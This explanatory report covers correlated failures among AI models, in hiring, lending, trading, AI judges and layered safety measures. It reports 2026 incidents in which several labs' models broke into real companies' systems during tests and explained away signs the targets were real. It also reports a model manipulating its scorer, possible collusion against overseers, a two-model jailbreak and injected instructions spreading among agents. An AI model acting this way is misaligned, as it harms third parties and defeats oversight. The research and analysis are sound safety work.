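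A shared vendor can also make discrimination harder to see. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators usually look for a ratio below 0.8. But in 10.6% of individual positions, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin.

### Who loses when the number of jobs is fixed

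If the number of jobs is fixed, monoculture changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, argue that applicants can even gain from it on average. In their model, firms rely on estimates of an applicant's true value that contain random error. All firms share the same estimate under monoculture, whereas each makes its own under polyculture. Every firm sets a cutoff that just fills its jobs.

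When all firms use the same model to assess applicants (monoculture), an applicant above the cutoff gets an offer from every firm and can take their favourite. Offers go to more people when firms use different models (polyculture), so successful applicants more often settle for a lower choice. This advantage depends on applicants wanting different employers. If they all ranked the employers in the same order, monoculture could not improve the average applicant's outcome, because the same jobs would be filled either way.

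Employers do worse under monoculture, where they all share one estimate of each applicant, than under polyculture, where each makes its own. Some of the strongest applicants also do worse, because a single estimate that is too low can shut them out everywhere, whereas under polyculture only one firm needs to recognise their ability. As the number of firms grows, firms under polyculture hire almost exclusively the best applicants, provided very large errors are rare. Hedden and Raghavan note that if such errors are common, the result approaches a lottery.

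Hedden and Raghavan also dispute that monoculture makes any particular person more likely to miss out. Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, compete for two jobs, and nothing is known about how the algorithms rank them. C misses out in two of the six possible orders if the ranking is shared, and in 12 of the 36 possible combinations if the rankings are separate, so the chance is one third either way. This would change if every available algorithm were known to be biased against some group, because sharing one algorithm would then be sure to exclude a whole group.

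A shared algorithm can combine many sources of information. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms selected better people when they shared a ranking based on the average of all their estimates than when each used its own ranking. They did worst when they shared a ranking based on a single estimate. But to produce the averaged ranking, competing firms would have to pool their information, which they may be unwilling to do.

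Kim and colleagues tested Peng and Garg's predictions on their set of résumés, with 60 applicants and 30 jobs. When all firms used one model, successful applicants got jobs they preferred more, and sending many applications gave less of an advantage. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made a person about twice as likely to get a job when firms shared a model, and about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random. This favours applicants who can't apply widely. For employers, the latest models from different companies worked best because their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity, even though their errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models.

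### Why lending may be different

Peng and Garg's model fixes the number of jobs, but a bank can lend to everyone it considers creditworthy. Monoculture can therefore increase the number of people who get no loan. Suppose three banks each wrongly reject 10% of reliable borrowers. If their errors are independent, only 0.1% of reliable borrowers are rejected by all three. If the banks use the same model and data, 10% are rejected by all three.

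Shared errors have the opposite effect on unreliable borrowers. If each of three banks wrongly accepts 10% of them, independent errors let 27% get a loan from at least one bank, while a shared model lets only 10% get one. But those 10% could borrow from all three banks, which would then lose money on the same people. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote a related criticism of lending before language models, in which the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale wrote that lenders' "converging methods of credit assessment failed spectacularly" when the economy changed.

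### Language models in a simulated market

Investors' mistakes can add up because their trades move the same price. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied a share's price, its true value, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between price and value, and compared what remained.

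The remaining behaviour had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over a large group could not reduce that variance below 0.010. This implies a correlation of about 0.48, so averaging over even a very large group would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging over two independent traders. More capable models were more correlated with each other, but sharing a developer made no significant difference.

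The correlations that remained after the adjustment partly reflect responses to price trends and analysts' opinions, and some of those responses may be sensible rather than mistaken. More capable models may simply respond to the same information more consistently. The statistical evidence is also weaker than 21 separate observations would be, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and each model appears in six of them.

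Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one share, whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They started with traders who bought and sold at random and replaced more and more of them with copies of one language model. The price followed the true value more closely as the proportion of language-model traders grew. The agents' agreement helped the market because they all had accurate information.

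In another version, every agent received eight comments each round claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. When the value jumped to 120, an agent that believed the comments would estimate the value at below 100 and sell when it should have bought. With only language-model traders, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The agents traded in the right direction 42% to 68% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

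The comments were themselves a common cause of failure, because every agent read them. Each market contained only one language model, so the experiment didn't test whether a mixture of models would have done better. The researchers' theory predicts that mixing models would not remove errors caused by shared information.

Others have found weaknesses that several models share. The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* describes a University of Liechtenstein experiment with ten trading systems based on language models. The researchers altered news headlines by swapping in near-identical letters or adding hidden text, and this fooled all ten systems. In the worst case, altering headlines about one stock on one day cut a system's total return by about 18 percentage points. In a separate test by the investment firm Elm Partners, four popular AI models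 all took much more risk than suited the investor they were told to represent.

### What investors' holdings show

Evidence from real portfolios is harder to interpret. According to The Straits Times, Meng and Chen, at New York University, studied nearly one million holdings of institutional funds and found that portfolios had become more similar as the use of AI spread, especially among firms that used it more. Using a mathematical model, they also estimate that a profitable trading signal could now lose half its excess return in about 18 months, compared with five to seven years before AI became widespread.

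The similarity could have other causes. Investors crowded into the same technology shares long before they used language models, and firms that adopt AI early may have preferred those shares anyway. Trading programs have also moved together without language models. Ross and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a fall that briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value.

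A sudden change in one model would be a better test of whether shared models make funds trade alike. For example, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, funds that relied on them had to switch or do without. If those funds' trades became less alike during the 19-day withdrawal and more alike afterwards, while other funds' trades did not, the shared model would be a likely cause. Researchers would need to know which model each fund used and have daily records of its trades, but funds don't normally publish either.

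## Safety arguments that depend on agents being different

When employers or investors use similar models, a shared mistake can leave someone without a job or distort a share price. Agents that write software, move money or probe computer networks can do more serious harm. Most plans for preventing that harm rely on another agent, safeguard or developer to compensate when one fails.

### One model can check another

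People can't read everything that AI agents produce, but other models can. Finding a fault is often easier than doing the work well, so the checking model need not be more capable than the model it checks, though it must be right in the cases where that model is wrong.

Kim and colleagues tested using a model's answers in place of the answer key. On their two leaderboards, they used the most accurate model from each company or architecture as a judge and marked other models' multiple-choice answers against the judge's. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, often by more when the model came from the same company or family as the judge, and underrated more accurate models.

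Simple arithmetic explains both errors. The judge wrongly gives credit when both models choose the same wrong answer, and wrongly withholds it when the other model is right and the judge is not:

error in the score = P(both choose the same wrong answer) − P(only the judge is wrong)

Suppose a judge grades a model's answers to four-option questions by comparing them with its own. The judge is right on 80% of the questions and the model on 60%. If both are wrong on 15% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge accepts wrong answers on 9% of all questions and rejects right answers on 5%, so it overrates the model by four percentage points. If their errors were independent and they picked wrong options at random, the judge would underrate the model by about nine points. It would then overrate only models that do worse than random guessing.

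These judges never read another model's explanation. Goel and colleagues ran a test closer to how people use AI judges. Nine open-weight models, given no answer key, marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions. The 39 models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, and the researchers used those answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge, as measured by CAPA.

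One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was right 51% of the time. The judge therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order, and it probably accepted many wrong answers from both.

Across the nine judges, the correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Much of this reflects ability, since accurate models deserve higher scores and also resemble capable judges more. After adjustment for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.60 and 0.65 for judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for larger ones. The adjustment may be incomplete, because a model's multiple-choice accuracy is only a rough guide to how well it writes answers. Goel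 and colleagues also point out that the correlation doesn't establish that similarity causes higher scores. To test that, they would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

The scores did rise with accuracy for every judge, so a similar judge still provides useful information. It is least useful for finding faults it shares with the model it judges.

A model may also target its checker's weaknesses. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained a small Llama 2 model on 120 invented documents that mentioned ways to manipulate language models. They then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when it expected another language model, and never when it expected a person. The training documents supplied the idea, and Llama 2 is now an old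 model, but the result shows why a checker's error rate on ordinary work may not apply to work designed to get past it. Agents trained in the same way might also cooperate against an overseer, which would defeat checks that rely on their having different aims.

### Training one model with another

As models become more capable, people may be unable to judge their work well enough to train them. One proposal, weak-to-strong training, is to train a stronger model (the student) on labels from a weaker model that people trust (the supervisor). The student can surpass the supervisor if it uses what it has already learned instead of copying the supervisor's mistakes.

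Goel and colleagues tried this with 12 pairs of small models on 15 language tasks:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

Student models improved more when their errors were less like the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but only −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor. Dissimilarity therefore seems to help, though less than the unadjusted correlation suggests.

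The students did learn things that only their supervisors knew. When the supervisor was right and a student trained on correct labels was wrong, the supervisor's student was right 42% of the time. When the supervisor was wrong and the student trained on correct labels was right, the supervisor's student was right 72% of the time. If a supervisor and its student have the same gaps, the student can't learn the missing knowledge from the supervisor, and it has no knowledge of its own to correct the supervisor's mistakes.

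### Several imperfect safeguards add up to a strong one

No known method makes a model completely safe, so developers combine several. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compared this approach, called defence in depth, to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together reduce infections although none is fully effective.

Combining safeguards can greatly reduce risk if they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, they fail in one case in ten, and a single safeguard with a 1% failure rate would be better.

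The online shop has a smaller version of this problem. Suppose a faulty feature reaches customers only if the writing agent makes a mistake and both the reviewing and testing agents miss it. Each agent fails on 10% of tasks. The mixture model from earlier gives these results:

| Correlation between the agents' failures | Faulty features per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 109 |
| 0.5 | 505 |
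| 0.8 | 802 |

If the shop assumes the three agents fail independently, but they share a model and their failures have a correlation of 0.5, it will underestimate the number of faulty features by a factor of 50.

Replacing one agent can recover much of the loss. If the testing agent's failures became independent of the other two agents' failures, which stayed correlated at 0.5, the number of faulty features would fall from 505 to 55. Even an independent tester that missed 30% of faults would cut the number to 165. This supports Dung and Mai's advice that researchers should often prefer a less reliable safeguard if its failures are less correlated with those of existing safeguards.

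Dung and Mai also compared seven techniques for making models behave as intended, and listed seven conditions under which they might fail, such as a sudden jump in a model's capabilities or a model pretending during training to share its developers' goals. Training on people's ratings is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. Training on another model's ratings and weak-to-strong training are each vulnerable to the same five and one more. All three are easy to add to current training methods, so developers have a strong incentive to combine them, even though each adds little protection against the others' weaknesses.

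Other combinations look better, such as pairing a technique that trains models to debate each other in front of a judge with one that directly adjusts a model's internal representations. In Dung and Mai's table, these two share only one weakness, which is that both are vulnerable if a model draws dangerous general lessons from its training. Six of the seven techniques have that weakness. The table is based on Dung and Mai's judgements rather than measurements, and they call the analysis exploratory. Two techniques can also share a weakness without failing on the same occasions.

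Safeguards may be more alike than they seem. Goel and colleagues cite research on unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The developers of unlearning proposed it as a complement to training models to refuse harmful requests, but later work found that the two methods have similar effects on a model.

### Many agents can contain a faulty one

If one AI system were far more capable than all others, there would be no comparable system to stop it when it went wrong. In a world of many agents with different owners, a faulty agent would need services from the others, which could refuse to deal with it, report it or help to shut it down.

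*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, builds a detailed proposal around a world like this. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform any task people routinely can, and argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents with complementary skills. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse them, and a fourth assign the work and combine the results.

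Tomašev and colleagues propose that such agents trade services in a controlled market with four layers of defence:

- market rules, such as deposits that agents forfeit if they cause harm, and automatic halts when activity surges
- minimum standards for each agent, including resistance to attacks and a reliable way to stop it
- monitoring by people and software, which would also look for groups of agents whose joint abilities suddenly increase
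- outside regulation, including liability, insurance and limits on how much power any agent or group can accumulate

They suggest that such a system may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can observe and restrict interactions between agents more easily than a model's internal reasoning.

The proposal states that its layers should be robust enough if their failures are "largely uncorrelated", but it does not test whether they would be. It also counts the possibility that agents are copies of one base model as an advantage, since copies are less likely to have conflicting aims. This similarity would help agents work together but make it harder for them to contain each other. Suppose a market has 1,000 agents, divided equally among three base models, and an update makes one of the models behave dangerously. The market then has to contain about 333 faulty agents at once,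 and some of the agents monitoring it may have the same fault.

Some proposed safeguards would also need to account for shared models. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to build reputations from their past behaviour. If each copy of a model has its own reputation, one copy's bad behaviour won't count against the others, although it is evidence about all of them. Tomašev and colleagues also want independent bodies to supply the AI judges that settle disputes over whether an agent has done its job, but two independent bodies can license the same model. They do recommend research into rules that would maintain diversity among agents.

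Hammond and colleagues are more worried about similarity. They expect many agents to run on a few similar models and to share weaknesses, biases and security flaws. They cite a simulation in which one manipulated image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps required grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If every compromised agent compromises one more at each step, reaching a million takes about 20 steps.

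Differences between agents can also create risks. In another experiment that Hammond and colleagues cite, researchers tried to get insecure code from a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one with few safeguards. They succeeded less than 3% of the time with either model alone. Using both raised the success rate to 43%, because the researchers could give each model the part of the task it could do and would not refuse.

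Bengio and colleagues warn that agents may fail together if they share a base model or tools, but say evidence from deployed systems is still limited. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that no single party can implement all the measures needed against failures that build up across many agents.

A world with three base models is still less exposed to a single fault than a world with one. But the number of agents is a poor guide to how well they could contain a faulty agent. The number of base models, and how similar they are, would be more informative.

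### Different developers will not make the same mistake

Developers choose their own training data, rewards and tests. If one company accidentally rewards reckless behaviour, there is no obvious reason for its competitors' models to become reckless too. And if even one developer avoids a mistake, its models could help detect it in other companies' models.

Some evidence about this came between July and September 2026, when Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had entered other organisations' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. The table draws on Anthropic's own investigation, Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* and Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).

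| Model | What it did | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used a leaked password or key to enter a security company's database | Kept calling its surroundings a simulation and continued |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
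| Anthropic's internal research model | Entered accounts belonging to unrelated organisations | Eventually recognised that they were real and stopped |
| Google's Gemini | Entered three companies' systems, once by guessing a password and twice with login details it found online | Stopped each time, according to Google |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Exploited a security flaw at another company | Meta did not say in August |

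Anthropic also found a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

One interpretation is that separate companies produced models with the same dangerous tendency. Anthropic concluded that its models pursued their tasks recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. If the Google and Meta models acted for similar reasons, the three developers made much the same alignment mistake.

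But the tests were also alike. *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* (Hindustan Times) reports that the Israeli company Irregular was involved in the incidents at all three developers. A configuration error had left its tests connected to the internet. Anthropic's models were told to break into a target and retrieve secret information. They were also told that they had no internet access, but not which systems were off limits. Even a well-behaved model might attack a real system if it had good reason to think everything it could reach was part of an exercise.

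Regardless of why the models behaved as they did, the incidents show that a shared supplier can undermine separate developers' precautions. The companies trained their models independently but bought tests from the same firm, so one kind of error exposed all of them.

Two findings suggest that the error doesn't fully explain Claude's behaviour. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model continued until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the same model also took unauthorised actions on the internet in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it access. Neither finding shows how Gemini or Muse Spark would behave.

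An incident at OpenAI may be better evidence of a tendency across developers, but news reports disagree about how it happened. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports that an OpenAI agent exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet, whereas Engadget attributes the incident to the same configuration error as the other incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) supports the first account. It states that OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment.

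The models did not all respond alike, even within one company, which is some evidence against a uniform tendency. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

However, a model that stopped once might not stop again. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the test on its internal research model, the model usually continued the attack. Anthropic had first explained that its models seemed to have believed they were in a simulation, but it had to revise this explanation because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Google's similar explanation for Gemini therefore needs the same kind of checking.

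The public accounts also don't give the number of tests in which a model had accidental internet access and did no harm. To compare the developers fairly, researchers would need to run every developer's models through the same exercises, preferably built by more than one testing company. They could then increase the evidence that a target was real and record when each model stopped.

### How the safeguards would have performed

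The incidents also provide a small test of layered safeguards. Anthropic checked whether several of its monitoring systems would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. The filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work in Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three, and those in Anthropic's coding agent would have stopped two. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because it would have accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that the targets were simulated. A reviewing agent can adopt an error from a writing agent's explanation in the same way.

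The safeguards therefore did not all have the same weaknesses, which supports using several. But three incidents are too few to estimate a correlation, and some of these monitors are new. Safeguards that fail for different reasons in normal use can also all be absent during a test. During the actual tests, Anthropic had deliberately turned off its cybersecurity safeguards, as is normal when measuring what a model can do. The configuration error also removed the barrier to the internet, which left little except the model's own behaviour to prevent harm.

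### When similar agents are safer

Several correlated safeguards are usually still better than one. In the shop example, a single agent without any checks would let through 1,000 faulty features in 10,000, while three agents whose failures have a correlation of 0.5 would let through 505. The danger is that the shop expects 10 faulty features to get through and takes risks that only such a low number would justify.

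Correlated behaviour can also make a group of agents safer when one bad agent is enough to cause harm. Suppose any one of 100 agents could cause a disaster, and each has a 1% chance of behaving dangerously. If they behave independently, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If they always behave alike, the chance is 1%, but if one is dangerous, all 100 are, and there is no safe agent to stop them.

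Shared components can also make repairs faster, because a developer can correct a fault once and update every agent that runs on the model. Similarly, changes at one testing company, Irregular, protected several developers. Irregular told all the affected developers about its error in late July and later said it had fixed all known problems, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

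Having several developers helped bring the fault to light in this case. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models had entered said they had not detected the intrusions.

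## Ways to make agents fail differently, and how well they work

Designers can try to make agents' failures less alike by varying the model, the instructions or the kind of check. Programs are useful for testing such changes because researchers can run many of them on the same inputs and count how many fail together.

### Voting among programs

Nogueira and colleagues had 12 language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. They used three prompts, which asked for just a solution, a solution with step-by-step reasoning, and an unconventional solution. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem, two thirds of them edge cases such as the largest allowed input.

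They then simulated voting by groups of three and five programs. A group passes a test if most of its members do, and it counts as reliable only if it passes every test for the problem. Redundancy effectiveness is the share of the possible gain that voting achieves:

effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability of one program) / (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability of one program)

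Suppose three programs each fail three of 30 tests, so none is reliable alone. If their failures were independent, a majority vote would pass any one test 97.2% of the time and all 30 tests about 43% of the time (0.972³⁰). If all three fail the same three tests, voting gains nothing and effectiveness is zero.

Groups of three achieved 0.43 of the gain that independent failures would give, and groups of five achieved 0.44. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for five, whereas independent failures would have raised it to roughly 0.95. These reliability levels are somewhat uncertain, because by the researchers' own counts only about 68% of the retained programs passed every test, and averaging by problem instead of by program may not explain the whole gap between that figure and 0.88.

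The table shows effectiveness when the programs in a group had something in common and when they differed in that respect.

| | Three programs, same | Three programs, different | Five programs, same | Five programs, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most, and changing the prompt hardly helped. Hard tests may partly explain why the groups fell short of independence, but all the groups faced the same tests. In groups of three, each of the 12 models still gained more from voting with other models than with itself.

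Even so, no combination beat the best single model. The most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, scored 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98. The pair whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an effectiveness of 0.69 in groups of five.

The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Voting can still help in such cases because the programs fail on different tests. It is less safe to assume that their failures would also differ on new inputs.

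Contest problems have precise specifications, so this study provides little evidence about ambiguous requests like the online shop's. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reused Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor problem to test 48 programs written by AI agents. According to Ghanem, the programs often failed together where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. This result looks better than Nogueira and colleagues' partly because it counts individual failures, while they required a group to pass every test.

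### Estimating diversity without an answer key

A designer often has no answer key and can only see how much the agents' answers differ. Yang and colleagues, whose comparison of personas with different models appeared earlier, propose a measure for this called K*, the effective number of channels. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Convert each agent's full answer, including its reasoning, into an embedding of length 1.
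2. Put the similarity of every pair of answers into a matrix, and divide the matrix by the number of agents.
3. Find the matrix's eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1 and show how the answers are spread over separate directions.
4. Calculate K* = 2^H, where H = −Σ λᵢ log₂ λᵢ.

If two answers have a similarity of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, H is 0.29 and K* is 1.22. Identical answers give a K* of 1, and completely dissimilar ones give 2.

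Yang and colleagues compared uniform and mixed teams of the same sizes, from two to 16 agents. These are the results for voting on ARC, a set of school science questions:

| Team | K* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same instructions | 1.20 | 81.3% |
| Same model, different personas | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Different models, same instructions | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Different models, different personas | 1.52 | 87.5% |

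Giving agents personas raised K* more than using different models did, but it raised accuracy less. K* measures how different the answers are, whether or not the differences are useful. Yang and colleagues therefore calculated it separately for right and wrong answers, and found that accurate teams had more variety among their right answers than among their wrong ones. But that calculation needs an answer key, and the main advantage of K* is that it doesn't need one. Tieman and Markou found that similarity of meaning did not predict shared errors, which is another reason not to choose a team by K* alone.

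Personas helped large mixed teams more than small ones. Across seven tests, they raised accuracy from 68.1% to 72.5% with two agents and from 73.6% to 81.1% with 16. Two agents with different models and personas scored 67.7%, compared with 65.3% for 16 uniform agents.

Voting probably doesn't explain the two-agent team's success. If ties are settled at random, a vote between two agents is right exactly as often as the two are on average, however different their errors. The pair probably did well because its members were individually more accurate than the uniform teams were on average, and that average included teams built on the weakest model.

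### When repeating the best model works better

Adding a weaker model can make a vote worse even if its errors are independent. Suppose the shop has a reviewing agent that is right 90% of the time and adds two others that are each right 70% of the time. The majority will be right only 86.8% of the time, because the weaker agents sometimes outvote the stronger one. If the added agents were right 80% of the time, the majority would be right 92.8% of the time.

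Some systems combine agents' answers into a new answer instead of voting. In a mixture of agents, several models propose answers and another model, the aggregator, merges them. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reported that a mixture of open-weight models beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a GPT-4-based judge compares a system's answers with GPT-4's.

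Li, Lin and colleagues tested whether the gain came from using different models or from merging several answers in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025). They gave the same aggregator either one answer from each of six models or six answers from the best model. The best model alone had a win rate of 53.1%. Merging answers from the six models raised this to 59.1%, while merging six answers from the best model raised it to 65.7%.

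They then tried three models, one best at general knowledge, one at reasoning about code and one at mathematics. On an equal blend of the three kinds of question, the best mixed team scored 60.0%, barely above the 59.7% from repeating the best all-round model. Using the right specialist for each kind of question scored 62.7%. The mixed team was therefore useful only if the designer didn't know which kind of question was coming.

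Across more than 70 combinations of models and temperatures, better proposals and more diverse proposals both improved the result, but quality had a larger effect than diversity in all three subjects. Even when two models were equally good, mixing them did not always beat repeating one. Two models that each scored about 66% on general knowledge reached 70.7% together, while repeating one gave 71.3% and repeating the other gave 69.0%.

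These models are now old, but *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer ones. Chen tried all 455 possible teams of three from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, a majority vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than the team's best member on a hard set of questions, and two points less on an easier set. The vote of 15 models on Colombian law also did worse than the best model alone.

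Mixing models did better when Chen used six of similar accuracy. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from the best model. With three answers per team, the mixed team scored an average of 2.7 points higher than the best model's repeated answers. It scored higher in all 60 splits of the questions into one set for measuring the correlation and another for testing the teams. On mathematics, where the models' errors were more correlated, the lead was two points and could have been due to chance.

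Running the best model several times is therefore usually better than mixing models when the others are clearly weaker and the designer knows which is best for the task. Mixing is more promising when several models are about equally good and tend to fail on different questions.

### The limit on any choice among answers

A vote can't produce the right answer if no model gives it. The same is true of a router, which sends each question to the model that seems most likely to get it right. If β is the fraction of questions that all the models get wrong, neither method can have an accuracy above 1 − β.

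Chen measured β for 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, so no method of voting or routing among them could score above 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%. A standard statistical method based on pairwise correlations had predicted that all the models would fail on only 2.1% of problems. Some of the 17 problems may have faulty answer keys.

The format of the questions also matters. For each of 79 hard science questions, at least one model chose the right answer when given multiple-choice options. When Chen removed the options, there were ten questions that no model got right. Multiple-choice tests can therefore overstate how often at least one model in a group would be right in open-ended work, where a lucky guess is unlikely.

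Getting close to the limit is also difficult. On an easier mix of questions, perfect routing would have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7%, but none of Chen's four routers captured more than a tenth of that gain. One of them, a language model, sent every question to the same model. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) argues that diversity helps only if the system is good enough at selecting an answer. In its experiments, merged answers lost to a single model more than 80% of the time, and having a judge pick one answer worked much better.

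Combining probabilities can also make a group too confident. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, estimate each agent's probability for every answer and multiply them, which is correct only if the agents have independent information. If two agents each give "yes" a probability of 80%, multiplying and rescaling gives 94% (0.64 / 0.68). But if both learned the answer from the same web page, the second agent adds no information, so the probability should stay at 80%. The method still chose answers more accurately than voting or debate on six sets of questions, so it may be more useful for choosing an answer than for estimating how likely that answer is to be correct.

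### Choosing models by their measured errors

Vendor names are a poor guide to which models will fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues found no consistent benefit from also changing the vendor when the models already differed, and Nogueira and colleagues found large differences between pairs of models from different companies. A designer can instead measure how much the models' failures overlap.

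*Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) proposes running each candidate model once on a set of sample tasks, then choosing a team based on the models' quality, how correlated their errors are and how much their answers diverge. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) explains why accuracy alone is an unreliable basis for choosing a team. In its example, a team with an average accuracy of 81% gets a question wrong because nearly all its GPT models make the same error, while a more varied team averaging 72% gets it right.

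*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the best way to divide five forecasts per question was among Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and a specially trained model. Grok ranked only third in accuracy by itself, but it was the hardest model to replace because its forecasts were less correlated with the others'.

The shop mainly needs to know how often a reviewing agent misses the writing agent's faults. Suppose reviewer A misses 8% of faults that engineers planted and 24% of the writing agent's own, while reviewer B misses 15% and 18%. B is the better choice, even though A catches more of the planted faults. The shop would need a fairly large sample to be sure, because chance could easily produce a six-point gap with 200 of the writing agent's faults for each reviewer, but would be unlikely to with 500.

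Ghanem recommends measuring again whenever either model changes, because an update can improve both agents on average but cause both to start missing the same faults. If the shop compares many pairs, it should also retest the best one on new faults, because that pair's score will be partly due to luck.

### Checks that do not use a language model

Some checks don't rely on a language model's judgement. A static analyser searches code for known kinds of fault, a fuzzer feeds a program unusual inputs to see whether it crashes, and a formal proof shows mathematically that code meets its specification. Ghanem prefers these checks wherever they apply because they don't share the tendencies a language model learns in training.

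Fuzzers and formal proofs don't cover every kind of failure. A fuzzer can find a crash but may miss a silent data leak. The operating-system kernel seL4 has a proof that its code meets its specification, but the proof depends on assumptions about the hardware and the rest of the software. A program can also meet its specification and still do the wrong thing if the specification is wrong.

Tests have the same limitation, which is why the shop's faulty returns feature passed them. Suppose an employee adds an example in which a customer orders on 1 June, receives the goods on 6 June and returns them on 3 July. That is 32 days after the order but only 27 after delivery, so the employee has to decide whether the shop should accept the return. A single test based on that decision would expose the fault, whichever model wrote the code.

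A retrieved document can help in a similar way if it contains the missing fact. If the reviewing agent looks up the shop's returns policy and finds "30 days from delivery", it no longer has to guess. But if both agents retrieve the same outdated policy, they will share its error.

Specialised models that do not process language, such as fraud detectors trained on payment records, may also make different mistakes from a language model. However, different kinds of models can still fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite an experiment by McDonnell and colleagues in which three conventional machine-learning models detected network intrusions and predicted hospital readmissions. The models were wrong together 3.5 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent, and 57% of errors occurred when they agreed. The experiment did not pair any of them with a language model,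 so it does not show how much that would help.

### How people lose their independence

People have blind spots too, but theirs come from different training and experience. Ghanem argues that a human reviewer's errors should therefore correlate less with a model's errors than a second model's would, but adds that this depends on how the person reviews the work. In one study Ghanem cites, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

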